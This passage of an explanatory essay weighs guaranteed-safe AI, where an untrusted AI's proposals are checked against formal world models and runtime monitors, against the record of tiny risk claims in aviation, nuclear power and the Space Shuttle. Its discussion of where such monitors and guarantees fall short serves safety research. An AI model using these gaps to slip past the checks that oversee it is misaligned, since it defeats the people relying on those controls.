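In one experiment, an agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns, without knowing which of 1,024 theories described the rewards. An unusually high reward made the machine explode and ended the game. Across 10,000 games, a guardrail that kept many unlikely theories prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. One that kept few theories allowed frequent explosions and usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing one. The simplest guardrail, which averaged the predicted risk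 over all theories, allowed no explosions when the permitted risk was low. These tests show how the guardrails trade safety against usefulness, but 10,000 games are far too few to measure a risk of one in a million.

### The case against relying on world models

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no physical system today has the kind of guarantee that advocates describe. In his example, engineers formally verified properties of the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but nobody proved that the lander would land. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect code would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

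Dickson thinks the gap is much wider for the threats that matter most. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need accurate starting data, and Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson doubts that human-level AI would soon close these gaps, since human experts have already spent millions of hours on them. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

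Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that developers who use a world model still have to show that it matches reality. He would rather they spent that time studying specific threats directly. He also thinks the weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verification tools can handle, and that treating a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant.

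He later added that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He found it absurd to claim that sound over-approximations could be both feasible and tight enough to be informative. He supports monitoring systems while they run, but thinks monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee.

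### Replies from supporters

Ammann agrees that large AI models are intractable to verify. She wants guarantees about a formal world model instead, with the untrusted AI only proposing actions or designs for a verifier to check. She considers this approach suitable for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

She answers the objection about incomplete data by saying that a model can be accurate without being precise. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers modeled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But she notes that this simplification has no certified error bound, so the example shows that a rough model can support good performance, not that it can support a claim that a risk is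 below one in a million.

She would use a monitor to catch errors in the model and switch to a backup controller. This works for errors that show up in ordinary data, but it gives no warning of an error whose first sign is the catastrophe. In the earlier example, a monitor could detect the shift of a tenth of a standard deviation after about a thousand steps.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, proposes a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof then has to show only that the machine obeys the list, which doesn't require simulating the human body. That makes the proof much easier, but the probability of harm now depends on whether the board was right that the listed sequences are safe.

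Omohundro also argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. A commenter replied that engineers connect that theory to their models using approximations chosen for each application and a lot of experimental data. Without such data, he argued, even an expert in quantum field theory couldn't work out in detail how water freezes under pressure.

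Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence, arguing that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that modelling is hopeless, but it doesn't show that a model can be accurate to one in a million. A model that is wrong 1 percent of the time may be good enough for a plan that succeeds 99 times in 100, yet that error rate is 10,000 times the threshold. They also say that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

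### Whether a weaker guarantee is easier

Agustín Martínez Suñé replied to Dickson that the guaranteed-safe approach doesn't require a zero failure rate, because its specifications and verifiers can both work with small probabilities of harm.

Dickson answered that for the worst threats only a guarantee close to 100 percent would be interesting. If a DNA synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen 1 percent of the time, attackers can keep trying until they get one. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50 percent confidence would be almost as hard to obtain as one near 100 percent, because both require a detailed simulation of the AI system and much of the physical world, and he asked for a counterexample.

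The evidence from verification partly supports him. Badings and colleagues' linear system took about as long to certify at 80 percent as at 99.9999 percent, so most of the work went into finding any certificate at all. But while a weaker guarantee may need a model that is just as detailed, it needs far less evidence that the model is right. About 300 observations without an error can show with 95 percent confidence that a model is wrong at most 1 percent of the time. Showing that it is wrong at most one time in a million takes about 3 million.

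## How tiny risk claims in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight have fared

Engineers have claimed tiny failure probabilities for aircraft, reactors and spacecraft for decades, and accident records show how some of those claims turned out. None of the claims described here came with a machine-checked proof, but each depended, as a certificate does, on someone's account of what could go wrong.

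### How aircraft makers support a claim of one in a billion

Aircraft makers must show that each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, is "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as not expected to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. The usual threshold is a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 50,000 hours, that gives a 5 percent chance of one such failure across the fleet.

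To support the figure, engineers draw a fault tree. They start with the catastrophe and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, then add or multiply the probabilities. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if a main system and its backup both fail, and each fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If the crew tests the backup before every one-hour flight, the chance of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰. If mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5 percent chance that it has already failed without anyone noticing. The rate of double failures is then

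10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which is 50 times the limit.

Besides this arithmetic, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the result wouldn't be catastrophic. If they can't show that several failures are independent, they must treat those failures as one. This rule deals with common causes without requiring anyone to estimate how likely they are.

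Aircraft software needs a different approach from parts that wear out and fail at random, because a programming mistake is in every copy from the start. Three computers running the same faulty program would fail together. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing can't establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. DO-178C, the industry's guidance on aircraft software, therefore sets objectives for how developers write and check the code. Software that could cause a catastrophe must meet 71 of them, including tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. Meeting these objectives doesn't establish a failure rate, so an aircraft can satisfy the 10⁻⁹ limit even though nobody has estimated the chance of a fatal mistake in its code.

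### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators said that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor and that the first aircraft's sensor was badly calibrated.

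Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake, but classed it as "major", two levels below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this decision in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It tested this in a simulator by moving the horizontal tail as MCAS would, but didn't simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots didn't face the other effects of one, such as a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

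Real crews had to deal with all of these at once. The day before the first aircraft crashed, its pilots regained control by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. The next day's crew countered more than 20 nose-down commands before the crash. According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing didn't have to analyse the failure more rigorously because it was labelled "major". The wrong assumption about pilots therefore also reduced the scrutiny that might have exposed it.

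The sensor itself may have been reliable enough for the "major" label, which allows a failure condition about once in 100,000 flight-hours. The MAX fleet had made roughly half a million flights by the second crash, or about a million hours if flights averaged two hours. Two sensor faults in that time is one per 500,000 hours, well within the limit. Boeing misjudged what would happen after the sensor failed.

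Across the whole industry, the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. The MAX's early rate was roughly 20 times higher. The industry total includes accidents from bad weather and pilot error as well as system failures, so it suggests that catastrophic system failures are very rare, but it can't confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for any particular failure.

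### Counting nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees with diagrams of how an accident could unfold. The first full assessment, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared this with three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), which is one in 5,000, or four times the predicted rate.

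Counting each melted core separately gives five, because three reactors melted at Fukushima. In 2011 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council counted about a dozen by including partial melts in older and experimental reactors.

| What is counted | Events | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the 1975 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents from causes in the risk assessments | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
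| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | about 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Partial melts and experimental reactors included | about 12 | 15,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 16 |

The main dispute is over which reactors are comparable. The 1975 study covered American reactors, while Chernobyl had a Soviet design whose power could surge when its cooling water boiled. Leaving out reactors of that type makes the comparison fairer but the sample smaller. With only American reactors, the prediction could still be right, because a true rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years would produce at least one accident in 4,000 reactor-years about 18 percent of the time. The same rate would produce at least three accidents in 15,000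 reactor-years about 4 percent of the time.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the excess to causes the analysts left out. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments kept operators from understanding what was happening. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would dispute this. The 1975 study may have been about right for the causes it included, but one accident is very little evidence.

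Newer designs have much lower estimated risks. Westinghouse puts the core-damage risk of its AP1000 reactor at about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. By the zero-failure bound, confirming that estimate with 95 percent confidence would take about 6 million reactor-years without core damage. All the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA managers' estimate of the Shuttle's risk is the clearest example of a tiny risk claim that was wrong. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, reports that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

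NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39 percent under the engineers'. The table compares these estimates with others that Benjamin and colleagues collected. It also includes a study that NASA commissioned soon after the Challenger accident, as reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

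| Source of the figure | Chance of losing a Shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Study soon after Challenger | 1 in 78 |
| Limited risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Actual losses | 1 in 68 |

NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The managers' figure came from this kind of reasoning rather than a careful calculation. After Challenger, the National Research Council found that NASA relied too much on qualitative judgement, and it recommended more numerical risk assessment, according to the GAO's *Space Shuttle*. The thousandfold error is therefore evidence against unsupported confidence rather than against risk calculations.

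Feynman made a rough estimate from the operating record of the Shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first 125,000 seconds. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems. NASA's managers had also claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines.

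Feynman also described how successful flights had hidden a warning. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier missions, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. He replied that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant nobody understood how they behaved.

### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

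After three decades of shuttle flights, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model to recalculate the risk of earlier missions. Orr (2015) reports the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 near the end of the programme. A collectSPACE news article gives slightly higher early risks of 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

These figures are also estimates, and hindsight may have made the early ones too high. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have had only about an 8 percent chance of completing the 24 missions before the Challenger accident.

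Benjamin and colleagues then excluded from their analysis what engineers had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that a detailed risk assessment just before Challenger's last flight would have produced an estimate about a fifth of the true risk. If the true risk was 1 in 10, known causes accounted for 2 percentage points and overlooked ones for 8. Proving that the known causes contributed less than one in a million would have reduced the total only from 10 percent to 8.

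The Shuttle's risk also rose unexpectedly after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam, in response to a workplace-safety directive. More foam then broke off and hit the Shuttle, which raised the total risk by about 80 percent. A certificate based on the old foam would no longer have been valid.

### How far these cases generalise

Benjamin and colleagues usually found the total risk to be a few times the known risk when engineers had done a detailed assessment, or could have. The ratio was about 3 for early Atlas rockets and 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry. For a new system built under time pressure with unfamiliar technology, Benjamin and colleagues suggest allowing for unknown risks about four times as large as the known ones, or up to nine times as large in extreme cases.

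A certified bound of 10⁻⁷ leaves enough margin below a threshold of one in a million only if unknown risks shrink along with known ones. Benjamin and colleagues think they often do, because a general fix, such as inspecting the Shuttle's surface in orbit, protects against several kinds of damage. They warn that a narrow fix for one known problem doesn't reduce unknown risks in this way. But their data come mostly from systems with risks between 1 in 2 and 1 in 20,000, far above one in a million.

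Human error and shared causes recur in these cases. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed more than 50 failures and serious incidents, mostly in spaceflight, and found that human mistakes were the main underlying cause. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong exponent in the flight software and later checks missed it. Formal verification might have caught that mistake if the specification had contained the right value, but it would not have corrected Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

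The sample is small, and it is biased towards failures because investigators study disasters closely but an overcautious risk estimate rarely leads to an inquiry. There have been too few accidents to measure how often careful estimates are wrong, and there are no machine-checked bounds to compare those estimates with.

### Learning from failures

Commercial aviation shows that very low accident rates are possible. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that a passenger's risk of dying per boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators achieved this partly by investigating accidents and changing aircraft, training and procedures.

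Rockets improved in a similar way. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a new rocket typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each problem once it appeared. A rocket that started with a 1 in 10 chance of loss and kept improving at that rate would need about 660 flights to reach one in a million, and would fail about six times along the way. Real rockets stop improving long before that. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell during its first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after major events such as the two disasters.

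Even a working feedback system can be too slow. When a problem appears in service, the FAA recalculates the risk using the method in its *TARAM Handbook*. After the first MAX crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, a US House committee later revealed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after that estimate. Regulators could still ground the MAX and Boeing could redesign it, but after a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to make corrections.

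Near misses can provide feedback without a disaster, but only if people interpret them correctly. In November 2025 a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville, killing 15 people. Investigators hadn't yet determined the cause but said that cracks in the part holding the left engine may have contributed, according to a New York Times report reposted in Slashdot's *Boeing Knew About Flaws in UPS Plane That Crashed in Louisville*. The same part had fractured at least four times on three other aircraft. In 2011 Boeing told owners that such fractures wouldn't endanger a flight.
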